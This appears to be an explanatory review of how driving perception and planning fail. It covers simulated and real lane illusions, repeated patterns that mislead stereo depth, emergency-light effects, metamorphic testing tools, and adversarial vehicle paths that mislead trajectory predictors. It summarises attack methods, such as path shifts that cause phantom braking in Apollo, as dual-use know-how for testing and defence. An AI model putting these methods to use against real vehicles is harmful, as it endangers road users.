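| Detector | Method | Clean accuracy | Drop | Clean F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Labels every pixel | 69.4 | 4.1 | 49.2 | 11.5 |
| GANet | Finds key points and groups them | 88.1 | 7.5 | 83.3 | 14.6 |
| UFLD | Picks a position in each image row | 69.9 | 4.4 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| BezierLaneNet | Fits a curve | 75.5 | 5.5 | 48.0 | 8.5 |
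| LaneATT | Adjusts preset lines | 78.9 | 5.3 | 53.8 | 10.9 |
| CLRNet | Adjusts preset lines | 88.2 | 4.7 | 83.4 | 9.5 |
| LaneFormer | Adjusts preset lines | 90.0 | 5.3 | 86.1 | 10.4 |

The paper reports that GANet lost the most accuracy and SCNN the least, but SCNN started from a lower score. Illusions reduced SCNN's F1 score by 23% of its original value, compared with 18% for GANet and 11% for CLRNet. UFLD's F1 score fell by the fewest points, but that drop was a quarter of its original score.

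The results are weak evidence about which method is best. Four of the five methods have only one detector each, and the three detectors that adjust preset lines range from 54 to 86 in clean F1. The averages also aren't quite comparable, because those for CLRNet and LaneFormer weight the four categories equally and those for the other five detectors don't. With equal weights, LaneATT's accuracy drop would be 4.8 points, about the same as CLRNet's and smaller than LaneFormer's.

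### What a five-point average hides

The drop in performance depends heavily on severity. Detectors lost 2.51 points of accuracy and 6.94 of F1 at level 1, and 19.07 and 33.89 at level 5. The overall average accuracy loss was 5.27 points. If all five levels counted equally, levels 2 to 4 would have to average only 1.6 points, less than the loss at level 1, so the most severe images must have little weight in the average. A different mix of severities would give a different average, and nobody has matched the mix to real roads.

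Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose a lane detector works perfectly for a one-minute drive except for three consecutive seconds, when it finds nothing. Its accuracy falls by 5 points, about the average drop in LanEvil, but at 45 mph the car travels 60 metres in those three seconds. Sato and colleagues' road patch needed 0.9 seconds on average to push a car out of its lane. If the same errors were scattered over single frames, the car would hardly move off course.

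Even points counted as correct can have sizeable errors. For a camera with a 90-degree view 1,280 pixels wide, a 20-pixel error is about 0.3 metres on the road 10 metres ahead and 0.9 metres at 30 metres.

Two illusions at once lowered accuracy only slightly more than one. In a small test with 100 images per combination, GANet lost 8.9 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7.5 for single illusions in the main test. With shadow and reflection together it lost 9.2, less than it lost to either alone in the main test (9.6 and 10.0). The tests used different samples, so this doesn't show that a second illusion helps, but the effects are clearly not additive.

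### Illusions in closed-loop tests

LanEvil also tests complete driving systems in eight of its scenes, two from each category. A run counts as misled if the car moves more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. This is a noticeable swerve, but much less than the 0.735 metres needed to leave a highway lane in the work on road patches.

Road damage pushed openpilot over this threshold in 92.31% of frames, and tire marks led it into a wall. LMDrive, a vision-language driving model, crossed the threshold 77.5% of the time with illusions and 11.25% without them. In one case, light and shadow from a railing led to a collision. Shadows had barely changed the other vision-language models' answers, so scores for answers evidently don't predict how such a model will drive.

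There is no comparable rate for openpilot on clean roads, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.31% is due to the road damage. Each run also began only 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, whereas a car on a real road would usually have followed ordinary lane lines for several seconds before reaching it.

The papers treat openpilot as a system built on lane detection. Newer releases plan the car's path without using lane lines, and neither paper specifies which release it tested. If they tested a recent release, the swerves would show that tire marks can disturb a model that predicts a path directly, and the lane-detection scores wouldn't explain the swerves.

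In the 2024 study, Baidu's Apollo stopped in six of eight runs. An unnecessary stop is a different failure from a swerve, and might cause a rear-end collision on a fast road but little harm on a quiet one.

### Do simulated shadows stand for real ones?

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,400 real images covering all 14 types, along with matching clean ones, by driving the same routes at different times and in different weather. A LaneATT detector trained on TuSimple, a set of real highway images, lost more accuracy on them than LaneATT had lost in simulation:

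| Category | Drop on real images | Drop in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 7.48 | 2.43 |
| Traffic obstruction | 8.61 | 2.66 |
| Shadow | 13.55 | 6.59 |
| Reflection | 12.84 | 7.59 |

Shadows and reflections were the most harmful in both cases, which is the best evidence that the benchmark's broad ranking is right. We can't conclude that real illusions are two or three times as harmful, because the researchers hand-picked the real images for their illusions and the two detectors differed in size and training data.

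The simulated training images contain no designed illusions, and TuSimple also lacks shadows and reflections, according to the dataset comparison in the LanEvil++ paper. Both detectors were therefore tested on conditions that were rare or absent in their training data. Recordings from a large fleet include many shadows, so a production model trained on them could show a much smaller drop.

The other checks on realism are less direct. A hundred people rated the naturalness of simulated images at 3.89 out of 5 and real ones at 3.98, but people and networks may notice different flaws. Detectors trained only on simulated images scored 4.6 to 7.4 F1 points lower on three real datasets than detectors trained on those datasets. The detector trained on TuSimple had an F1 of 96.77 on TuSimple but 48.34 on the simulated LanEvil test set. That drop reflects both the illusions and the differences between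 simulated and real roads, so it can't show how realistic the simulated illusions or roads are.

In the 2026 paper, the team rebuilt four routes on a tabletop road, using adjustable lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A small robot car using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without these illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second robot, controlled by vision-language models, completed 23 of 40 without them and 4 of 40 with them. The light and the camera were real, but the first robot moved at 0.2 metres per second with a crude steering rule, and both robots often crashed even without the illusions.

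The 2024 team also drove a full-size car through a real shadow with driver assistance switched on, and the car steered noticeably off course. The car was unreleased, and a confidentiality agreement prevented the team from naming it or giving details, so nobody else can check the result.

### Training models to ignore illusions

The defence in the 2024 paper, Attention Area Mixing (AAM), teaches a detector to ignore the things that distract it. It works as follows:

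1. Find hard examples, meaning images on which the detector scores below average.
2. Compute which regions of each image most influenced the output.
3. Keep the regions that don't overlap a real lane line, such as the edge of a shadow.
4. Paste them into other training images, leaving the correct lane labels unchanged.

AAM raised accuracy on the illusions by an average of 3.76 points for LaneATT and UFLD, compared with an average of 1.24 for competing methods. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, the standard defence against small computed perturbations, lowered accuracy by 1.45 points because it does not prepare a model for changes as strong as shadows.

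LanEvil++ presents an extended version called MIDA. For lane detectors, MIDA also cuts out regions that the detector wrongly neglected, and the gain rises to 4.23 points. For vision-language models, it adds text before each question. An optimiser searches for text that makes the model more likely to respond to hard images with "I will focus on the factors affecting the road" but does not change its answers to ordinary images.

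MIDA raised the answer scores of two vision-language models, DriveLM and Dolphins, by 3.82 points. Illusions had lowered their scores by only 2.38 and 1.39 points, so most of the gain must come from something other than resisting illusions. Perhaps the models answer road questions better when told to concentrate on the road. It is also unclear how much the added text helps. In a test of its settings, DriveLM scored 80.93 with the best text setting, compared with 80.91 on the altered clips with no defence. If both figures refer to the same clips, the text alone had almost no effect.

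### Repeated stripes and stereo depth

Some patterns mislead a system in the same way whether an attacker supplies them or not. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and looks for the same point in both. The point's sideways shift between the pictures, called disparity, gives its distance:

$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the disparity. Nearer objects shift more.

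Stripes make the matching ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the cost of a match, which is low when two points look alike, as

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$, where $s$ is the spacing of the stripes in pixels. Take cameras 0.3 metres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A surface 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 15 and 25 fit almost equally well, and they correspond to 20 metres and 12 metres. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) points out that only one of these matches lines up the beginning and end of the object. When a long fence runs out of the picture on both sides, that clue is missing.

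The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study of how repeating patterns can make perception systems miscalculate distance. Sara Rampazzi's team, which prepared the study for the November 2026 computer-security conference ACM CCS, found this weakness in several sensors, traditional matching algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, the perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger braking. Rampazzi stresses that a striped fence or other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

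The university's account gives no error rates, and other experiments suggest that repetition alone often isn't enough to cause an error. In *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, so the researchers had to optimise the structure of the pattern to get an effect. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found repeated blocks among the most effective features of a patch, but in combination with other features. Probably most fences cause no errors, and a few cause them at particular distances because of how far apart the stripes appear in the image.

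One common safeguard is to match the pictures in both directions, left to right and right to left, and discard pixels where the two results disagree. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this check on a small image, where it rejects 1,440 of 10,000 pixels, mostly at the edges of objects. The check can fail on stripes, because matching in both directions may give the same wrong stripe. A better test for stripes is whether a second match is nearly as good as the best one.

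The Florida team's fix for traditional algorithms detects repeated patterns and stops the system from selecting a wrong depth. For AI models, the team changed the models themselves to respond differently to such patterns. AI models need a separate fix because, as *STEREOFLOW* (2026) explains, most of them reduce several plausible matches to a single estimate. A planner that receives only "12 metres" can't account for 15 and 20 metres being almost as likely. Withholding the estimate also creates a problem, because the planner must then decide whether to brake for something at an unknown distance.

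Other natural scenes also remain difficult for stereo models. *MLG-Stereo* (2026) makes some of its worst errors on a standard test set at thin railings, and *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) shows a recent model failing on reflections and lens flare. Attackers can also produce flare deliberately. In *DoubleStar* (2021), light from two projectors 9 metres away created a false object close to the camera. He et al. scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera. Even though the other lens was clean, the resulting streak of light appeared as a surface 2 metres away, when the real surface was 21 metres away.

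### Flashing emergency lights

Emergency lights, which are meant to make a vehicle easier to notice, can disturb the models that detect it. *PaniCar* (2025) describes how this could lead to a crash. A fire engine or police car is parked in the lane at night with its lights flashing, and a car with a distracted driver approaches under driver assistance. If the lights hide the parked vehicle from the detector, they act as an environmental illusion, even though no one intended harm.

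*PaniCar* treats deliberate use as a separate case, in which an attacker switches on emergency lighting when a particular car approaches. The light and the detector's error are the same as in the accidental case, and the only difference is that the attacker chooses the timing.

### Worst case and expected harm

Security researchers usually measure an attack by its worst case, and safety engineers weigh natural hazards by how often they occur:

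$$R_{\text{attack}} = \max_{\delta\in A} h(\delta), \qquad R_{\text{natural}} = \sum_i p_i\,h_i .$$

Here $h$ is the expected harm from a perturbation, $A$ is the set of perturbations an attacker could produce, and $p_i$ is how often vehicles encounter natural perturbation $i$.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that fence shadows cause a dangerous swerve once in 10,000 encounters, a rate that would look negligible in most tests. A large fleet that encounters a million of these shadows a day would make 100 dangerous swerves a day. A printed patch that works 97% of the time causes no swerves unless someone puts it on a road. Halving the number of shadows that cause swerves would halve the natural risk, but removing half of the working patches would not reduce the worst-case harm if an attacker could still use the most harmful one.

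LanEvil doesn't measure the worst case. Its designers chose the severity levels and didn't search for the most damaging shadow, so an attacker could probably do worse. LanEvil also doesn't measure how often drivers meet each illusion. For LanEvil++, Zhang and colleagues ranked the categories of illusion using American and British crash records, how often each appears in driving datasets, and failure rates in openpilot logs. But the average drops in performance don't weight each illusion by how often drivers meet it.

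Natural failures can also recur. If a railing's shadow misleads a model at five o'clock on a sunny afternoon, it may mislead every car with that model on that road until the sun moves, and again the next day. An attacker who discovers this only needs to get the target to the existing shadow at the right time. The rarity of that shadow across the road network would then offer little protection.

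## Metamorphic testing: finding errors without knowing the right answer

LanEvil can score a lane detector on shadows because the CARLA simulator stores the position of every lane line. Footage from a real drive lacks that information. People can label lane lines by hand, but nobody can label each of a million images with a single correct steering angle, because a range of angles keeps the car in its lane. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct, and driving models don't have one that is easy to apply.

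Metamorphic testing checks a program's outputs against each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still test a sine function by running it on 1.3 and on 1.3 + 2π, which must give the same value. If the results differ, the function has a bug. The computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed the method for ordinary software in 1998, and about twenty years later researchers began applying it to neural networks that steer cars.

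### What a metamorphic relation states

A metamorphic relation pairs a change to the input with the change it should cause in the output. If $T$ is the change to the input, $g$ the expected change to the output and $\eta$ a tolerance, a steering model $m$ satisfies the relation on an image $x$ when

$$|m(T(x)) - g(m(x))| \le \eta .$$

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the exact version, with $\eta = 0$, then relaxes it because a slightly different angle can be just as safe.

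Suppose a model outputs 4 degrees to the right for a picture of a gentle bend, and a tester then adds rain to the picture. Rain doesn't move the road, so $g$ returns the angle unchanged. With a tolerance of 3 degrees, the relation holds if the model outputs 5.5 degrees for the rainy picture. If it outputs 12 degrees, the two angles differ by 8 degrees and the relation fails.

In other relations, the output should change. Mirroring the picture should turn a steering angle of 4 degrees right into about 4 degrees left, so $g$ reverses the sign. Adding a pedestrian to the road should make the car slow down, perhaps by at least 20%, so this relation is an inequality.

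If a valid relation is broken, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. A model can also pass when both outputs are wrong. If it steers 12 degrees on both the dry picture and the rainy one, the relation holds even if 12 degrees takes the car off the road. A model that always outputs a steering angle of zero would pass the rain test and the mirror test on every image.

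### DeepTest: weather filters and neuron coverage

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) tested three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which placed second, third and sixth in a contest run by the online school Udacity. It changed recorded road images in nine ways: adjusting brightness, adjusting contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating, blurring, adding fog and adding rain. The fog and rain came from Photoshop filters.

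DeepTest chooses among the many possible combinations of image changes using neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. DeepTest applies pairs of random changes to an image, keeps the result if it activates new neurons, and tries the successful changes again. With 100 starting images, this raised coverage from 46% to 88% in Chauffeur's image network and from 25% to 51% in Epoch.

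It is less clear that coverage is worth raising. Tian and colleagues point to its correlation with the steering angle, which was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for the other two models. Even a correlation of −0.1 is statistically significant with enough images.

An output counted as an error if it broke this relation:

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original image, $\theta_{ti}$ is the model's angle for the changed image, $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the tolerance. DeepTest therefore still uses labels, but it reuses the human's angle from the clear image so that the tester doesn't have to label the foggy one.

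The tolerance also grows with the model's inaccuracy. The errors appear to be measured on a scale where 1 equals 25 degrees. If so, with $\lambda = 5$, Chauffeur can be off by about 14 degrees before an output counts as an error, and the less accurate Epoch by about 18.

At that setting, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from the coverage-guided combinations and 330 from simple changes. Rambo's errors in fog account for 4,112 of these, nearly two thirds of the total, and probably reflect a single weakness. The totals also depend heavily on $\lambda$. The fog count alone falls from 9,018 at $\lambda=1$ to 2,801 at $\lambda=10$.

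Tian and colleagues then retrained Epoch on about two thirds of the fog and rain images. Its squared error on the remaining images fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The same filters produced both the retraining and test images, so the improvement might not carry over to real weather.

### DeepRoad: generated snow and rain

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's weather looks fake. Its fog resembles a dimmed picture mixed with smoke, and its rain is just lines drawn over the scene, whereas real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the image. If a model fails on such a picture, the cause could be either a flaw in the model or the unrealistic weather.

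DeepRoad generates the weather with a neural network called UNIT, trained on sunny Udacity frames and 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain. UNIT doesn't need pictures of the same road in different weather. To add snow, an encoder compresses a sunny frame into a code that sunny and snowy frames share, and a generator turns the code into a snowy frame. As in PhysGAN, another network, trained to detect fakes, helps make the generator's output realistic. Training also requires a frame translated into snow and back to resemble the original, which should make UNIT less likely to move the road.

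The table shows how many frames changed a model's steering output by more than each tolerance:

| Model | Weather | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur | Snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman | Snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn | Rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | Rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
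| Rwightman | Rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most consistent of the three models, although the other two had ranked above it in the Udacity contest. A ranking based on ordinary footage evidently doesn't show which model is most consistent in altered weather.

Strangely, every one of Autumn's 5,279 inconsistent frames in rain is off by more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that Autumn steers by optical flow, while UNIT translates each frame separately. If the generated rain flickers from one frame to the next, the optical flow will contain motion that doesn't occur in real driving. In that case the test corrupted Autumn's input, and the result is weak evidence of how Autumn handles rain.

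### Random points and Apollo's lidar

DeepTest and DeepRoad tested contest entries, but in 2018 Zhou and Sun tested Baidu's Apollo, which controls real vehicles. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) cites their result as evidence that metamorphic testing finds fatal errors in lidar perception.

Apollo uses a map to discard lidar points outside the region of interest, the roads and junctions where a vehicle can drive. A neural network then detects obstacles in the remaining points. A few stray points outside the region, from an insect or sensor noise, should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear. If $O$ is the set of obstacles detected in the original scan and $O'$ the set detected after adding the points, the relation is $O \subseteq O'$.

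Zhou and Sun scattered random points outside the region in recorded scans, which normally held more than 100,000 points each, and compared 1,000 pairs of scans for each number of added points:

| Points added | Scans in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one scan, ten points were enough to make a pedestrian disappear.

These rates may understate how often the relation failed, because Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles. If a real car vanished and a false one appeared, the number stayed the same. But they also left out Apollo's object tracking, which might have kept track of an obstacle that detection briefly missed. Random variation between runs could explain some of the 2.7%, but not why the rate rises twelvefold as the number of points grows.

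Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested adding such cases to the training data. Zhang, Towey and colleagues later tested Apollo's camera perception in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023). They found that obstacle detection became inconsistent when they changed the brightness of particular regions of a scene, much as a shadow would.

### Relations drawn from traffic rules

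Early tools relied on a handful of relations written by hand. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) derives them from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Several language models turn each rule into a relation with three parts: a type of road, a change to the scene, and what the car should then do. For example, if a red light appears at an intersection, the car should slow down. AutoMT keeps the version that best passes a consistency check.

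A vision-language model then describes a recorded clip so that AutoMT can choose a relation that fits the clip. An image editor makes the change the relation calls for, and a video generator turns the edited image into a new clip.

Three experts in metamorphic testing judged how well the relations matched the rules, and more than 93% of their ratings were favourable. Six driving models broke AutoMT's relations in 9% to 28% of tests, compared with 5% to 16% for nine relations from earlier research. AutoMT's changes were more varied and sometimes harsher, including dust storms and crashed cars, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean it is better at finding faults that would occur in ordinary driving.

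Of AutoMT's tests, 59% were invalid for the German clips and 52% for the Californian ones, usually because the image editor had failed to make the requested change. Tests built from the hand-written relations were invalid about as often (50% and 61%), so image editing was a bigger obstacle than the relations.

### Searching for the worst violation

All the tests so far are open-loop. Yousefizadeh and colleagues used metamorphic relations in closed-loop CARLA tests of Interfuser, a driving system that combines cameras and lidar. Their tool, CoCoMEGA, runs a scenario $s$, applies a perturbation $q$ such as an extra pedestrian, and runs it again. It looks for pairs with

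$$E(s,q) > 0,$$

where $E$ measures how badly the two runs break the relation. The car may brake a second later in one run than in the other, so CoCoMEGA aligns the two speed records in time before comparing them.

Each simulation takes about two minutes, and there are too many possible pairs of scenarios and perturbations to simulate them all. CoCoMEGA therefore evolves two populations together, one of scenarios and one of perturbations. It combines members of each population with selected members of the other, and scores each member by the worst violation it has helped to cause. High-scoring members become parents of the next generation. CoCoMEGA also keeps some unusual members so that the search doesn't return the same failure repeatedly.

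In one group of relations, the car had to slow by at least 20% when, for example, a pedestrian appeared or night fell. With a budget of 200 simulations and moderate thresholds for severity and difference, CoCoMEGA found 3.8 distinct violations on average, compared with 2.1 for random search and 1.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. Such violations can't have been very rare, since random search found more than half as many as CoCoMEGA.

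A broken relation can expose a problem before it causes a serious failure. Searches for dangerous traffic behaviour often target collisions or near misses, but a metamorphic test can also catch a car braking hard on an empty road for no good reason.

CoCoMagic, a later tool from the same team, searches for cases where one version of a driving system breaks a relation much more severely than another version does (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*). This suits software that is updated regularly. It also makes a badly chosen relation less harmful, because the search does not target cases where both versions break it equally.

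### Checking relations while the car drives

Checking a metamorphic relation requires no label, so a car can do it while driving. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor, MarMot, that mirrors each camera image and runs both versions through the driving model. The car uses only the steering angle for the original image, and the angle for the mirrored image should be equal and opposite. MarMot measures the mismatch, smooths it over several frames and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

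MarMot can also darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it. Each relation requires one extra run of the model and an image change that takes little compute. A model with memory needs a second copy of that memory, so that the mirrored images don't affect the memory used for the real drive.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on recordings from a small rover that follows coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second, and from NVIDIA's DAVE-2 in a simulator. They compared it with SelfOracle, which trains an autoencoder to reconstruct normal images and raises an alarm when a new image reconstructs badly. The table gives the share of failures that each method detected before the vehicle left its lane, using MarMot's mirror relation and a variational autoencoder:

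| Vehicle | Cause of failure | Mirror relation | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, circuit 1 | Image filters such as fog or noise | 35% | 9% |
| Rover, circuit 1 | Physical changes such as an obstacle | 44% | 10% |
| Rover, circuit 1 | Badly trained model | 100% | 0% |
| Rover, circuit 2 | Image filters such as fog or noise | 65% | 10% |
| Rover, circuit 2 | Physical changes such as an obstacle | 56% | 10% |
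| Rover, circuit 2 | Badly trained model | 100% | 0% |
| DAVE-2 in simulator | Weather and darkness | 54% | 100% |
| DAVE-2 in simulator | Badly trained model | 43% | 79% |

The mirror relation's false-alarm rates in normal driving were 0% and 10% on the two circuits and 20% in the simulator. The autoencoder's rates were 0% on both circuits and 17% in the simulator.

The autoencoder examines only the image, so, as expected, it missed badly trained models on the rover. Its success in the simulator is harder to explain. MarMot's best relation also changed. For badly trained models in the simulator, the contrast relation detected 88% of failures, twice as many as the mirror relation. An engineer fitting MarMot to a new car couldn't tell from these results which relation to use.

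Time to react also matters. The image filters and physical changes usually sent the rover off its circuit within about 5 to 7 seconds, while badly trained models lasted 20 to 40 seconds on average, which gave MarMot far longer to detect the problem. The mirror relation also has limited use because it assumes a camera in the middle of the car and a simple lane-keeping task. A mirrored two-way road has traffic on the wrong side, so a model trained to keep right could reasonably give a different answer.

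### Models that answer in words

By 2026, researchers were applying the method to models that combine vision and language. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) concerns robots, and *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) tests two models, CLIP and BLIP, that identify underwater rubbish.

*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) reports that driving models of this kind can give different answers to identical inputs. Steering networks usually don't have this problem. Suppose a model changes its answer 10% of the time when it receives the same picture twice. If it changes its answer on 12% of rainy pictures, rain may have had almost no effect. The tester needs to run the unchanged picture several times before attributing the changes to rain.

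Consistency also matters less when a model's answers are often wrong. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) compared more than 25 models on labelled driving scenes, varying the resolution, the number of frames and their layout. The best models reached 57% accuracy, compared with 65% for people under similar constraints. A model with that accuracy could satisfy many metamorphic relations by repeating the same mistake.

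### Is a metamorphic test an attack?

Mathematically, an adversarial attack can be a metamorphic test. An attack on a steering model searches for the worst violation of the relation "a tiny change should not alter the steering", with the attack's success threshold as the tolerance. A tester could use the gradient-sign method unchanged for this search. Boloor and colleagues' search for black lines on the road, which scored each pattern by how far the steering departed from a run without lines, would also count as a metamorphic test. The overlap is explicit in the underwater study, where the search minimizes the change to the image while maximizing the change to the output.

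An attacker needs one change that they can make and that reliably causes harm, while a tester wants many different failures, including those caused by conditions nobody could create on purpose, such as fog. Tian and colleagues distinguish attacks, which look for the smallest noise that forces an error, from DeepTest, which looks for varied errors under realistic conditions. Some metamorphic relations don't involve a small perturbation. For example, a model fails if it doesn't slow down after a red light appears, which is a large change.

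The meaning of a pass also depends on how the tester chooses changes. In the toy steering model, an aimed change moved the output about a hundred times as far as a random change of the same size. A model could therefore pass a million tests with random noise and still fail against a competent attacker. Testing with attacks, however, doesn't measure how often rain will cause an error.

### False alarms

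Some relations are wrong. One that AutoMT derived requires a car to slow down whenever a 50 km/h sign appears, even if the car is already driving at 30 km/h. Another requires the car to keep its current speed at a green light, so a stopped car would have to stay stopped. Liang and colleagues respond that AutoMT avoids applying relations in the wrong situation by matching each one to the car's recorded speed.

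One of CoCoMEGA's relations requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering within one degree when the obstacle changes size. A wider obstacle can require a wider swerve, so a good driver could break this relation. Yousefizadeh and colleagues accept that wrong or overly strict relations can cause false alarms, but argue that imperfect relations still find real faults. Three safety experts rated whether the 50 most severe violations posed a safety risk, and the average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. Because these were the worst cases, the ratings don't show how many of the milder violations matter.

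The best estimate of false alarms comes from AutoMT's study of 118 test pairs, in which 15 licensed drivers judged whether each model's response was reasonable. In 14.8% of all judgements, the response broke the relation but the driver considered it reasonable. In another 29.3%, the response broke the relation and the driver considered it unreasonable. About a third of the alarms were therefore false in the drivers' view. The relations also missed about two in five of the responses that drivers considered unreasonable. In one case the car slowed for a red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers' judgement is also an imperfect standard, because agreement among them was only fair, with a kappa score of 0.25 where 1 is perfect agreement.

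DeepTest's false-alarm rate looks much lower. Its developers checked the 6,339 reported errors by hand and rejected 130, about 2%. They had already filtered the simple changes, keeping only those that left the model's average error close to its original value. The filter removes cases such as a 30-degree rotation, where the correct steering angle might change. But it would also remove a harmless change that the model handles badly on most images, and testers want to find such failures.

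Unrealistic images are the other main source of doubt. To limit them, CoCoMagic starts its search from scenarios based on real operating data and penalises large departures from them. Physical checks also help. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) generated artificial scenes of car interiors, without using metamorphic relations, and found that most of the failures recurred in physical tests. This is encouraging for rendered scenes, though a car's interior is much easier to reproduce than a snowy road.

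Even a faulty test can reveal a real weakness. One team testing a drone in simulation rotated every object in the scene but forgot to rotate the sun. They expected the drone to behave the same way, but at some angles a shadow fell across the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. The two scenes weren't equivalent, so the relation didn't strictly apply, but the team still fixed the problem by using a vision sensor less sensitive to changes in light.

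## Attacks on prediction and planning

A planner can receive an accurate list of the objects around it and still choose a bad manoeuvre. It may predict that a car will change lanes when the car is driving straight, stop for a box beside the road, or drive into a detected vehicle. An attacker can exploit these errors without a sticker, a laser or access to the camera.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues tested the end-to-end planner DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that stages near-collisions in photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes. DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle it hit in 95.9% of its crashes. The researchers counted a vehicle as detected if the detection rate was at least 50% at distances of 5 to 35 metres; with a threshold of 70%, the share falls to 89.3%. Perception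 may still have contributed to some of these crashes, because a model can detect a vehicle but misjudge its speed or heading.

### Driving a path that misleads the predictor

A predictor takes a vehicle's positions over the last two or three seconds and estimates where it will go next. Suppose a car drifts 0.4 metres to the left in half a second. Its sideways speed is 0.8 metres per second, typical of a lane change, so a simple predictor would place it 2.4 metres further left three seconds later. If the driver then straightens out, the prediction is wrong even though every recorded position was accurate.

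Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for paths that cause such errors. They started from recorded paths and shifted the points to increase the prediction error, for example the average deviation to one side:

$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(p_t-s_t)\cdot r_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted position, $s_t$ the true one, $r_t$ a unit vector towards the chosen side, and $L$ the number of predicted steps.

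The altered path must look like normal driving. No point may move more than 1 metre, which is the space on either side of a 1.7-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If a path breaks a limit, the search scales down all the shifts until the path complies.

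Across three predictors and three datasets, the average prediction error rose by 167%. A search without gradients worked about as well as one with them, because a path has only a few coordinates to optimise. The table shows results from one urban dataset, Apolloscape:

| Attack | Increase in average error | Deviation across the road | Deviation along the road | Deviations over 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
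| One prediction, shifts up to 1 m | 239% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| One prediction, shifts up to 0.2 m | 86% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |
| Every prediction for 3 s, shifts up to 1 m | 142% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |

Misleading the predictor for three seconds is much harder than misleading it once, because a car can't keep appearing to start a lane change without making one.

Zhang and colleagues treated a deviation of 1.85 metres, half a lane width, as likely to affect the vehicle's decisions. This threshold is a rough guide, because an error of 1.85 metres along the road doesn't put a car in another lane, and smaller sideways errors can matter. In their main example, a car driving alongside the victim shifted its path by at most 0.5 metres, which raised the average leftward error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The car's predicted path then crossed the victim's, and Apollo's planning logic output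 a braking rate of 12 metres per second squared, higher than most cars can reach on a dry road. The team reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

The attack paths change acceleration unusually often, but so do some normal paths. A detector based on this pattern caught 88% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of normal paths. These results support the claim that such paths could occur in real traffic, but they also mean that a human driver might be wary of a car driving this way.

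*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao et al., 2022) used a differentiable model of vehicle motion to generate realistic paths. The attack raised prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation it made the attacked vehicle leave the road or hit other vehicles.

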